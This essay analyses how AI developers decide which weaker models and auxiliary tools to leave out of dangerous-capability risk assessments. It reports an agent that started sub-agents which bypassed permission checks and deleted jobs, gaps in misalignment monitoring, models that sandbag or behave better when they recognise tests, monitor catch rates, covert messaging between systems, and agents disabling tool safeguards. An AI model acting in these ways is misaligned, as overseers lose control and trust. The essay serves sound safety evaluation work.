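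Another incident in the August report involved no outside system. An employee, whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this. A single simple action did damage in a place the monitors did not cover, and February's argument gives the least assurance about this kind of route. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

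The list also influences what the company looks for. In February Anthropic named events that would cast doubt on its assessment, including an "egregiously misaligned action" that could substantially raise the risk from one of the pathways in the report. Under a literal reading, an equally bad action on an unlisted pathway would not count. According to thezvi, the monitors look for contributions to the eight pathways and for general warning signs such as deception, deliberate sabotage and attempts to avoid oversight. Those broader instructions support Anthropic's claim that its defences extend beyond the list. thezvi suggests adding an instruction to look for anything the monitor can't explain.

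On this evidence, shared protections can reduce the risk from unlisted pathways, but only where they operate. Anthropic can support February's claim by showing that its monitoring covers nearly all the places where models can act. The summer incidents and the deleted jobs show that its monitoring lacked that coverage. They are stronger evidence against Claim 7, because Anthropic's staff had searched for dangerous pathways and had not listed one that soon occurred.

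### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating for this threat had been stable. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described the risk from Opus 4 as very low but "not completely negligible", and it used nearly the same words in the February report. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic corrected the Mythos 5 system card, whose summary had called the alignment risk "low" where a later section said "very low". Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in the August report.

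*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the institute's evaluation as the main cybersecurity incident behind the change. The report has a coverage date of July 15, but the institute's runs took place between July 25 and 28, so Anthropic considered evidence from after the period it was assessing. That was sensible, since a reader in August would want to know about it.

Anthropic raised the rating to allow for uncertainty, not because any part of its formula had grown. In terms of the margin test, its best estimate stayed about the same while the upper bound rose. The formula had no obvious place for the incidents, because cyberattack was not one of the report's threats and the behaviour was not one of the eight pathways, so Anthropic had to correct the rating by judgement.

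thezvi agrees that uncertainty about the whole approach justified at least "low", and he is inclined to call the risk "medium". Anthropic's reasons for the three parts made him slightly less confident that the risk is low, because he had expected stronger ones. Calculation can't settle the disagreement, because the ratings have no numerical boundaries. But the incidents did change a published conclusion, and they did so through a threat that had no chapter and a pathway that was not on the list.

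## Leaving out weaker models

Anthropic worked through its eight sabotage pathways for one featured model, Claude Opus 4.6. An appendix to the February report lists 18 other Claude models by name, as well as groups of models that customers had fine-tuned. Anthropic dealt with nearly all of these by comparing them with Opus 4.6.

This dominance argument saves a lot of work, but the most capable model isn't always the most dangerous one.

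### The argument step by step

Suppose an evaluator has tested a featured model and wants to omit a weaker one. For any given threat, the argument is:

1. Capability: the featured model does at least as well at every task that matters for the threat.
2. Exposure: it is at least as open to misuse and has at least as many opportunities to do harm itself.
3. Protection: its safeguards are no stronger.
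4. Behaviour: it is no better behaved, so it is at least as likely to help with harm or to cause it unprompted.
5. The featured model's risk is below the threshold.
6. The weaker model's risk is therefore below the threshold too.

The conclusion follows only if all four comparisons hold and risk rises with capability, an assumption that evaluators rarely state. The assumption is usually true of deliberate misuse but can be false for accidents. Anthropic's February threat model for sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, and a weaker model with the same access to the company's code would probably make more of them. An evaluator worried about accidents should focus on the least reliable model with important access.

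If one of the comparisons fails, the weaker model may still be safe, but the evaluator has to estimate how much more dangerous it could be than the featured model. Leaving out the weaker model is justified if that difference is smaller than the margin.

### Anthropic's three reasons

In its analysis of sabotage, Anthropic says that its other models pose similar or less risk than Opus 4.6, and that the vast majority have at least one of three properties. Each property supports different premises:

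| Property of the other model | Premises it supports |
|---|---|
| Similar results in alignment audits (tests for harmful goals and habits), and similar or less extensive use | Behaviour, exposure |
| Capability so much lower that the model would be of little concern even with dangerous goals | Capability |
| Uses that probably give it far fewer affordances, meaning access and opportunities to cause a catastrophe | Exposure |

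A full dominance argument needs all four premises, but Anthropic asks for only one of these properties. This is reasonable when the property is much lower capability, because Anthropic is claiming that such a model could do little damage whatever its goals were. That claim limits how large the risk could be without relying on a comparison with Opus 4.6.

The other two properties need more support. A model with similar audit results and similar use is covered only if it is also no more capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic supports this condition by describing Opus 4.6 as its most capable model. Having fewer affordances is a weaker reason to leave a model out, because a model with half the opportunities but a much stronger tendency to misuse them could be more dangerous. None of the three properties directly concerns protection.

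For automated research and novel weapons, Anthropic gives only the capability reason, using the same sentence for each threat. That sentence refers readers to a table, but the tables of test results in those two sections don't compare Opus 4.6 with weaker models. Nearly all the results are for Opus 4.6.

The exception is a test of bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Anthropic had not run it on Opus 4.6, so it reported Opus 4.5's score, which was 0.732 on a set of questions where human experts scored 0.623. Using the weaker model's score in place of the stronger one's reverses the dominance argument. If Opus 4.6 is at least as good, it would score at least 0.732, but ruling out a capability requires an upper limit on the score. The substitution did little harm because Anthropic had already concluded from the test that it couldn't rule out expert-level performance.

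### Two variants with their own assessments

Anthropic separately assessed the two models that least fitted its three properties. Both are lightly fine-tuned versions of released models, so Anthropic thought large hidden changes in their behaviour were unlikely and relied on automated behavioural tests.

One of them is a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to refuse fewer requests. Anthropic calls it a variant of Opus 4.5 in the introduction to the assessments and a variant of Opus 4.6 in the assessment itself. Staff don't generally use it for coding or give it as much opportunity for sabotage as the main models have, so it looks like a good candidate for omission if exposure is the only criterion.

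A helpful-only model that can do little harm itself can still affect the conclusion about the released model. Anthropic uses helpful-only models to measure dangerous capabilities because an ordinary model would refuse to answer many questions about biological weapons. If a helpful-only model deliberately did badly, the scores would be too low and Anthropic might wrongly conclude that the released model was safe.

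Anthropic found no clear sign of deliberate underperformance. It found modest increases in measures of deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage, all within the very low range of recent models. The variant was also significantly more cooperative when its instructions described it as having already copied its weights out of the company. Anthropic considers deliberate underperformance very unlikely but difficult to test for directly, and treats its alignment assessment as weak, indirect evidence of whether it occurred.

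The other model is Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic adapted for classified government work. It is based on a weaker model than Opus 4.6, but the other premises are doubtful:

- On exposure, it works inside a government, where one of the eight pathways would take place. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) judged that governments accounted for a large majority of the sabotage risk remaining after its own internal use.
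- On protection, Anthropic did not monitor how people used the model and did not require its biological classifiers.
- On behaviour, the model cooperated significantly more often with requests that would ordinarily count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended.

The tests showed little or no change in deception and sabotage, and Anthropic saw no reason for specific concern about sabotage. It considered the extra cooperation more relevant to misuse. It relies on users' security clearances and the isolated networks where they work to guard against misuse, although it notes that millions of people hold such clearances.

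These assessments do not cover some variants. Anthropic lists the alignment of other Claude Gov versions as unknown. It had not evaluated the alignment of other fine-tuned models or of the small models it uses for narrow tasks such as detecting misuse. It thinks the risk from these models is low almost regardless of their goals, because their capability or use is limited.

### Capability is not one scale

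The capability premise requires the featured model to match or beat every omitted model on every relevant task, but developers usually rank models by general ability. Anthropic published results for known biological weapons that show the difference. It divided its models into those with strong safeguards (ASL-3) and those with lighter ones (ASL-2), and reported the highest score any model in each group achieved. It named Opus 4.6 as the most capable ASL-3 model and Claude Sonnet 4 as the most capable ASL-2 model.

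| Test | Highest ASL-3 score | Highest ASL-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) |
| Virology questions with images | 0.483 (Opus 4.6) | 0.397 (Sonnet 3.7) |

In three of the six cases, the highest score came from a model other than the one Anthropic had named. An evaluator who tested only the named models would have reported too low a figure in those three cases.

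Chance may explain some of this, because the score on the first virology task is the best of five attempts, and one lucky attempt can put a slightly weaker model ahead. But the gap in the ASL-2 group looks too large to dismiss. Anthropic reported 0.55 for Sonnet 4 on this task in 2025, so Haiku 4.5 was ahead by 0.21 if Anthropic scored both models the same way.

Models can also differ in particular skills because of their training. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from the training data of Opus 4.6 and says this somewhat reduced the model's capabilities in this area. An older model trained on fuller data could therefore beat a generally stronger successor on the subjects the evaluator cares about.

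Reporting the highest score in each group is a good remedy. It captures any real differences, and if the differences are due to chance, the highest score will tend to be too high, which is the safer error when the evaluator wants to rule out a danger.

The remedy works only for tests that the evaluator has run on several models. Anthropic's trial in which participants planned a biological attack has ASL-2 results for Sonnet 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7, but not for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore had no direct evidence of how much Haiku 4.5 would help a planner, even though Haiku 4.5 had outscored Sonnet 4 on a virology task and was by then a major commercial product, while Sonnet 4 was a legacy model.

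Given Sonnet 4's 28-point margin in the trial, Haiku 4.5 would have to beat Sonnet 4 by more than Opus 4 did to reach the threshold. That seems unlikely for a model that Anthropic ranks below Opus 4. Based on the averages, which are uncertain, leaving Haiku 4.5 out of the trial was reasonable.

The margin on the virology task is only 0.04, and Haiku 4.5 was also the most capable model used as a starting point for the fine-tuned models in Anthropic's list. Anthropic presumes that each fine-tuned model has capabilities similar to the original's. It filters harmful material out of the training data, with a few exceptions for especially low-risk uses. But harmless biology data might still raise a model's score by 0.04, so the presumption needs evidence on this test.

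### Weaker models with weaker safeguards

Developers spend the most on protecting their strongest models, so the premise that a weaker model is at least as well protected as a stronger one is likely to fail. In a hypothetical example, a strong model could give an attacker 100 units of help, but its safeguards block 90% of it, so the attacker gets 10. A weaker model could give only 20 units, but the attacker gets all 20.

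| | Help the model could give | Share an attacker gets | Help received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Weaker model | 20 | 100% | 20 |

The weaker model gives twice as much help in practice. If the threshold is 15, the strong model passes and the weaker one doesn't.

Anthropic avoids this mistake for known biological weapons by analysing the ASL-3 and ASL-2 groups separately. It trains the ASL-2 models to refuse harmful requests, but they lack the real-time classifiers. Anthropic says many widely known jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's refusals) work on most of today's models unless classifiers protect them.

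Anthropic therefore argues differently for each group. It claims that safeguards keep the risk from ASL-3 models very low, and that ASL-2 models would add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to attackers. If the second claim is true, the lighter safeguards on ASL-2 models don't matter. But that claim depends entirely on how capable the models are, so the missing trial of Haiku 4.5 matters more than a missing trial of one more ASL-3 model would.

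Other evaluators can use the same method by dividing their models into groups with similar protection, finding the most dangerous model in each group, and assessing only that one. That model then has to dominate only the others in its group.

The groups need to reflect the safeguards users actually encounter, because these can differ for the same model. For example, Anthropic allowed a major life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers and gave exemptions to a few hundred other users. For these people, Opus 4.6 is a strong model with weaker safeguards, so its results with classifiers on are poor evidence of the danger. Anthropic treats misuse of an exemption as a separate route to a weapon, which it calls unlikely but not implausible. It relies on vetting and on monitoring trusted customers to guard against this. The contractor platforms where Anthropic's classifiers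 were off until April 2026 should have formed another group.

### A weaker model that the evidence did not cover

Anthropic's pilot report shows how the behaviour premise can fail even when capability is not the problem. Anthropic based its analysis on Opus 4 but designed it to extend to later models with similar capabilities and risks. By the time it finished the report in October 2025, it had also released Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

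Anthropic had to argue that Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 for the same conclusion to hold, because Opus 4.1 was moderately more capable and dominance therefore didn't apply. Before release, Anthropic ran a short alignment audit with an automated auditor, a published set of tests for harmful behaviour by AI agents, and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. None of the results made Anthropic more concerned than it had been about Opus 4. It then checked each claim its original conclusion depended on and found that all of them still held.

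Sonnet 4.5 failed this comparison partly because it was more capable. Haiku 4.5 failed because it had shown greater evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, and this also applied to Sonnet 4.5. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so good results are less convincing.

Haiku 4.5 was probably weaker than Opus 4, since Anthropic kept it under ASL-2, yet the report on Opus 4 did not cover it. Haiku 4.5 may even have been better behaved, since Anthropic thought its training represented progress on alignment. But it lacked evidence as trustworthy as the evidence for Opus 4.

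Anthropic warns that even a small amount of fine-tuning can significantly change a model's behaviour, so it expects nearly all new models to need at least a partial new audit. It exempts a small "patch" to an already evaluated model if the patch uses less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and Anthropic doesn't expect it to change the model's alignment. Light fine-tuning usually changes a model's capabilities less than its tendencies, so a developer can often reuse evidence about capabilities but has much less reason to reuse evidence about tendencies.

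### Which models the rules cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, requires each risk report to cover every model that is publicly available on the report's coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic doesn't have to test each model equally, and it can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It can therefore rely on dominance, as long as it states the argument.

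The rule for models that Anthropic uses only internally is narrower. A report must include an internal model if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies. The report can omit a weaker internal model, or one whose only unusual danger is its knowledge of biological weapons, because the rule doesn't mention that threat. Anthropic may have reasoned that few people can reach an internal model, but that limited exposure would need checking for each model.

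Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis in two situations:

- It publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those of every model it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

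The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, and small improvements can add up. Suppose that a 20% improvement counts as significant, and that Anthropic releases four models, each 10% better than the one before. If it publishes a brief analysis of each, no release triggers the rule, yet the fourth model is 46% better than the original. The regular reports limit how long this can continue. Between reports, much depends on whether Anthropic assessed each model properly or only noted that it resembled the previous one.

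Dominance carries over from one comparison to the next. If model A is at least as dangerous as B, and B is at least as dangerous as C, then A is at least as dangerous as C. Similarity doesn't carry over this way, because many small differences can add up to a large one. A developer who relies on similarity should therefore compare every new model with the one it tested thoroughly.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can compare a new model with a "safe reference model" and treat it as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer must know of no difference in capabilities, behaviour,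 affordances or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk. If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk.

These conditions cover all four premises, so they are stricter than requiring one of Anthropic's three properties. They also apply to one risk at a time, so a developer cannot use a model's general ranking to draw conclusions about every threat. The benchmark condition would catch a reversal like the one between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 if the developer had chosen a benchmark that shows it. The condition about known differences is weaker, because a developer who has not looked for differences may not know of any.

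The reference model must either have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The second option is lenient because an older model may never have been thoroughly assessed, in which case a new model that is no worse is not necessarily safe.

### Many models, and models that work together

Even a sound dominance argument covers only one omitted model at a time, so it limits the maximum risk from any single model but not the total risk from all models. To address the remaining risk, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide everything a developer deploys into subsystems, such as a model together with the software that monitors it. The developer first assesses the harm that subsystems could cause by acting alone, and then the harm that could come from their interactions.

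For subsystems acting alone, the simplest estimate gives each of *n* subsystems the same independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The probability that at least one does so is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a probability of one in 1,000 each, a thousand subsystems have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula for several reasons, including that developers respond to failed attempts. If a developer would shut down all its systems after catching one serious attempt, what matters is whether an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If every attempt has the same chances, that probability is

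*P*(succeeds) / [*P*(caught) + *P*(succeeds)]

This formula shows why a developer can't dismiss a weaker model on capability alone. In an invented example, each attempt by a strong model has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being caught. A weaker model has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding per attempt, but the developer watches it less closely and catches 0.4% of its attempts.

| | Succeeds | Caught | Succeeds before the developer catches an attempt |
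|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Weaker model | 0.1% | 0.4% | 20% |

The weaker model is a tenth as likely to succeed on any one attempt, but twice as likely to succeed eventually if it keeps trying. With the same monitoring as the strong model, its chance of eventually succeeding would be about 1%. Clymer and colleagues add that attempts aren't really independent, because a system that fails without being caught may learn about the safeguards. They suggest giving the system a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its chances.

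Interactions need a separate assessment. Clymer and colleagues recommend three steps:

1. Identify ways to cause harm that are easier for a combination of subsystems than for one alone.
2. Estimate whether the systems are capable of carrying them out together.
3. Estimate whether the systems are likely to do so.

For the second step, a developer could measure how the quality of a group's work changes as the group grows from 10 systems to 100 and then 1,000, and estimate how likely the systems are to exchange the necessary messages without a monitor noticing. Both methods are difficult at this scale, and systems might hide what they can do as a group.

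Experiments have shown that combined models can be more capable of harm than each model alone, so a weaker model that passes by itself may still belong in tests that combine it with other models.

Dominance can still reduce the number of teams to test. If the featured model is at least as good as the weaker models at every relevant task, and no better protected or better behaved, a team made up only of its copies should be at least as dangerous as a mixed team of the same size, so the evaluator could test that team and skip the mixed ones. As with single models, a mixed team needs its own test when a weaker model has an advantage under any of the four premises.

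Interactions between models can also weaken a safeguard when no model has harmful aims. In February 2026, Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to look for misaligned actions in its internal coding sessions, and this monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Sonnet 4.5 then removed common false alarms, an automated tool summarised what remained, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. In one test on 187 invented attacks, the Opus 4.5 monitor caught 91%, but the test did not include the Sonnet 4.5 filter. If the filter discarded half of the attacks that reached it, the two models together would pass on only about 45% of the attacks.

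Before leaving out a weaker model, an evaluator also has to check whether the featured model's safety depends on it. Anthropic's reasons for omitting weaker models would apply to Sonnet 4.5, which is less capable than Opus 4.6 and, as a filter, has little opportunity to cause a catastrophe itself. But the monitoring that Anthropic cites when it rates the risk from Opus 4.6 depends on how well that filter works.

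## Leaving out auxiliary tools

Ordinary software can change how dangerous a model is, just as the Sonnet 4.5 filter affects the risk from Opus 4.6. Nobody uses a language model by itself. A program called a harness passes it the user's request, stores the conversation, runs any code the model writes and determines when to stop. The user may also connect the model to a search engine or a specialised scientific model, or let it try again after a failure.

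A test score describes a model with one set of tools, and an attacker can choose a better set. Since the attacker can ignore any tool that doesn't help, the model with the best set is at least as dangerous as the model alone. A score from testing the model alone is therefore only a lower limit on the danger, and can't rule out a dangerous capability.

### Substitutes, complements and multipliers

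How much a tool adds depends on what the model can already do:

- A substitute does a job that the model already does at least as well, such as a translation program used beside a model that translates well. An evaluator can often leave it out.
- A complement supplies a step that the model can't do or does badly. As the earlier two-step example showed, an evaluator can't leave it out without evidence about the combination.
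- A multiplier makes the model succeed more often at things it can sometimes do already. Examples are more computing time, repeated attempts and better management of long conversations.

The same tool can be a substitute for one model and a complement for another. If a classifier blocks a model from doing a step, a tool that can still do that step becomes a complement, even if the model is better at it. A substitute can also help as a second opinion. If a model and a tool are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 84% of the time, so a person who can recognise the right answer benefits from having both.

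Multipliers can have a large effect on long tasks, even though they add no new skill. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of the time. If better record-keeping raises the rate per step to 99%, the model finishes 61% of the time.

A failed test is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts at that rate, and could tell when one had worked, would succeed 95% of the time. To show that such an attacker has at most a 10% chance, the evaluator would need about 570 failures in a row. This calculation is pessimistic because real attempts are rarely independent: a model that lacks some knowledge will lack it every time.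 But the evaluator needs evidence of that dependence before relying on it.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a harness can affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize runs, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and it tests reasoning rather than dangerous capabilities. ARC Prize reported results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day in September 2026. The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

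The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. An evaluator therefore couldn't justify leaving it out by arguing that attackers have little money.

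Whether an evaluator can leave out one multiplier depends on which others are in the test. Starting from low reasoning effort in the Standard harness, raising effort to the maximum adds 45 points, and switching to the Provider Adapter harness adds 80.5. Making both changes adds only 81, partly because the score can't go above 100%. Evaluators would therefore conclude that reasoning effort is vital if they tested only the Standard harness, but that it hardly matters if they tested only the Provider Adapter.

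OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement at the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. OpenAI found that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled the score. A developer has a commercial reason to investigate a low score on a reasoning benchmark, but less reason to look for a missing setting after a low score on a dangerous-capability test, where a low score is good news.

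ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it tests every company's model the same way. Comparing scores across the two harnesses defeats that purpose. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. For ruling out a dangerous capability, however, the higher score is the relevant one, because an attacker has no reason to use the same harness for every model.

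### Computing budgets in cyber tests

The puzzle results don't show how much a harness would add to a dangerous capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has closer evidence from cybersecurity, where it varied how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) the model could use on each task.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber challenges only when they had at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the strongest models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

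A fixed token budget cuts a model off earliest in the longest tasks. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have seen no model finish the attack, but would have been wrong to conclude that no model could. In a study of seven models on this network and a simulated industrial control system, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

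AISI nevertheless uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it measures trends. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. The cap lets AISI compare models, but it makes each one look weaker than it is. AISI also found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

An evaluator may be able to estimate the effect of a larger token budget without running the test at that budget. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a model scores 40% with 10 million tokens, the threshold is 60%, and each doubling adds 4 points. The model would reach about 53% with 100 million tokens and about 67% with a billion. The evaluator could then rule out the capability for an attacker who can afford 100 million tokens,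 but not for one who can afford a billion. The projection holds only if the pattern continues, and the evaluator has to repeat it as computing gets cheaper.

### When more computing adds little

Some larger inference budgets make almost no difference. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than evaluators typically use. They also condensed long conversations and let the models submit many answers.

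| Benchmark | Typical token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
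| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, an evaluator with a margin of several points could reasonably leave out the larger budget. The TerminalBench gain is small partly because the typical budget is already large, and scores were still rising at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath estimate is rough because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

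HealthBench shows why the evaluator has to consider each multiplier separately. A budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing, but repeated submissions raised the share of attempts that reached a set pass mark by 14 percentage points. Models got most of this gain within three submissions, which probably fitted within the typical budget. McFadyen and colleagues counted the best answer in each attempt, and models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Only someone who can tell which answer was best would therefore get the gain.

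Results from older models don't necessarily carry over to newer ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving as budgets grew. An evaluator could therefore have been right to leave out large budgets for the older models but wrong to do so for the later ones.

### Biological tools

Biology is harder to assess because many of the tools complement language models. Specialised AI models can predict protein structures, estimate the effects of genetic changes or propose new designs better than general language models can. But using these tools usually requires expertise, which a language model may be able to supply.

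In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that combining an AI agent with biological tools may create capabilities that don't appear when evaluators test each alone. The agent could make existing tools usable by people without training, and the combination could also help experts do things that neither they nor the tools could do before. The Forum therefore recommends evaluating agents and tools together. It also reports that agents may ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards, so an evaluator shouldn't leave out a tool just because its makers have restricted it.

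The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) noted a distinct lack of empirical data on the biosecurity risks of these tools. According to a summary of the report, the tools still had limited ability to model how pathogens cause disease. That was a reasonable argument for giving them lower priority, but it applied to the tools of 2025 and did not address what an agent could do with them.

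In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, took a first step towards measuring how well agents choose and use these tools. They tested seven language models as agents, first asking which tool suited a given job. Many models scored about 80% when the question named a function. When it described a design goal, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%, and some models often refused to answer. The researchers then asked the agents to carry out basic operations with two preinstalled tools. Many agents could do this, but not reliably, and they often failed because of a single mistake.

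These results show that agents can handle the early stages of using a tool, but not that the resulting designs would work, because nobody tested any in a laboratory. Lee and colleagues think their set-up probably underestimated the risk in one respect, because each agent worked alone from a single request, without a person watching who could have corrected a small mistake. They don't know which way the result would change if agents had to use several tools in sequence.

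In the RAND study, Lee and colleagues exclude tools that only display, label or analyse biological material, because such tools don't remove the main obstacles to designing a weapon. This is a sensible way to choose which tools to test first, but a tool's type isn't enough to justify omitting it from an evaluation meant to rule out a dangerous capability. Lee and colleagues also point out that real design work often uses a series of tools, including some that only display or process data, so a tool that is harmless by itself may supply the missing step in a longer process.

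### Do developers test these combinations?

Developers have tested some auxiliary tools, such as a specialised protein model used with Opus 5. Lee and colleagues found that a few developers had run such tests and reported low success, but often gave little detail about the method or gave results for only some models. Their example is OpenAI's system card for o1, a model from 2024. On a task with the protein-structure tool AlphaFold, a specially trained version of GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time, and every other model OpenAI tested, including o1, scored zero.

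A developer can't use those scores to leave out AlphaFold today. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on three computer-based biology tasks that require both biological knowledge and programming. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. The agents did best where they could draw on published knowledge and well-documented procedures, and worse on a task that required new reasoning. The tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that weak results from 2024 are poor evidence about agents in 2026.

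### The laboratory trial

Success at a computer doesn't necessarily help someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and language models (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

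The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models make a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If a developer's threshold were a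 doubling of success, the best estimate would be below it but the interval would extend above it, so the trial would not support a rule-out even if no tool were missing.

The result covers a particular set of aids:

| Participants could use | The trial did not include |
|---|---|
| Chat models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly those available in June 2025, without safety classifiers | Models released after August 2025, or from other companies |
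| GPT-5 from August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 from August 18 | Extra software built around the models, such as specialised biology agents |
| Search engines, videos, scientific databases and forums they could read but not post in | Advice from other people, or systems that automate laboratory work |

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate what people could do with additional software and tools, and their observations give a reason to take the warning seriously. Participants did better than expected at cell culture, which depends heavily on practical skill. They did much worse at a task that involved analysing DNA sequences and choosing materials, and the language models often gave them wrong answers. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make fewer errors in this kind of analysis, so such a system could help where the chat models were weak.

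No published result described here covers a novice working in a laboratory with a current agent and specialised biological tools, which is the combination that matters most for a rule-out. Hong and colleagues tested novices with chat models, while Liu and colleagues tested agents without a laboratory. A developer who combined the two results would still have to guess how they interact.

### A practical test for leaving out a tool

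An evaluator can leave out a tool if a trial with it, or an upper bound on its effect, keeps the result below the threshold. Sorting tools into substitutes, complements and multipliers helps the evaluator decide what evidence to collect, but doesn't replace it. The procedure is:

1. List the tools and computing budgets that the attacker in the threat model could realistically obtain.
2. For a possible substitute, check that the model does the same steps at least as well, that no safeguard blocks it from doing them, and that the tool adds little as a second opinion.
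3. For a complement, test the combination, or find a limit on how much the tool could help.
4. For a multiplier, measure the result at several levels, and keep going until it stops rising or reaches the most that the attacker could afford.
5. Use the highest result, with or without the tool. Then check that all the omitted tools together can't raise it above the threshold.

The highest result matters because a tool can lower a test score. Lee and colleagues gave agents increasingly detailed instructions, and on one task the extra detail seemed to make them perform worse. An attacker who noticed this could leave the detail out.

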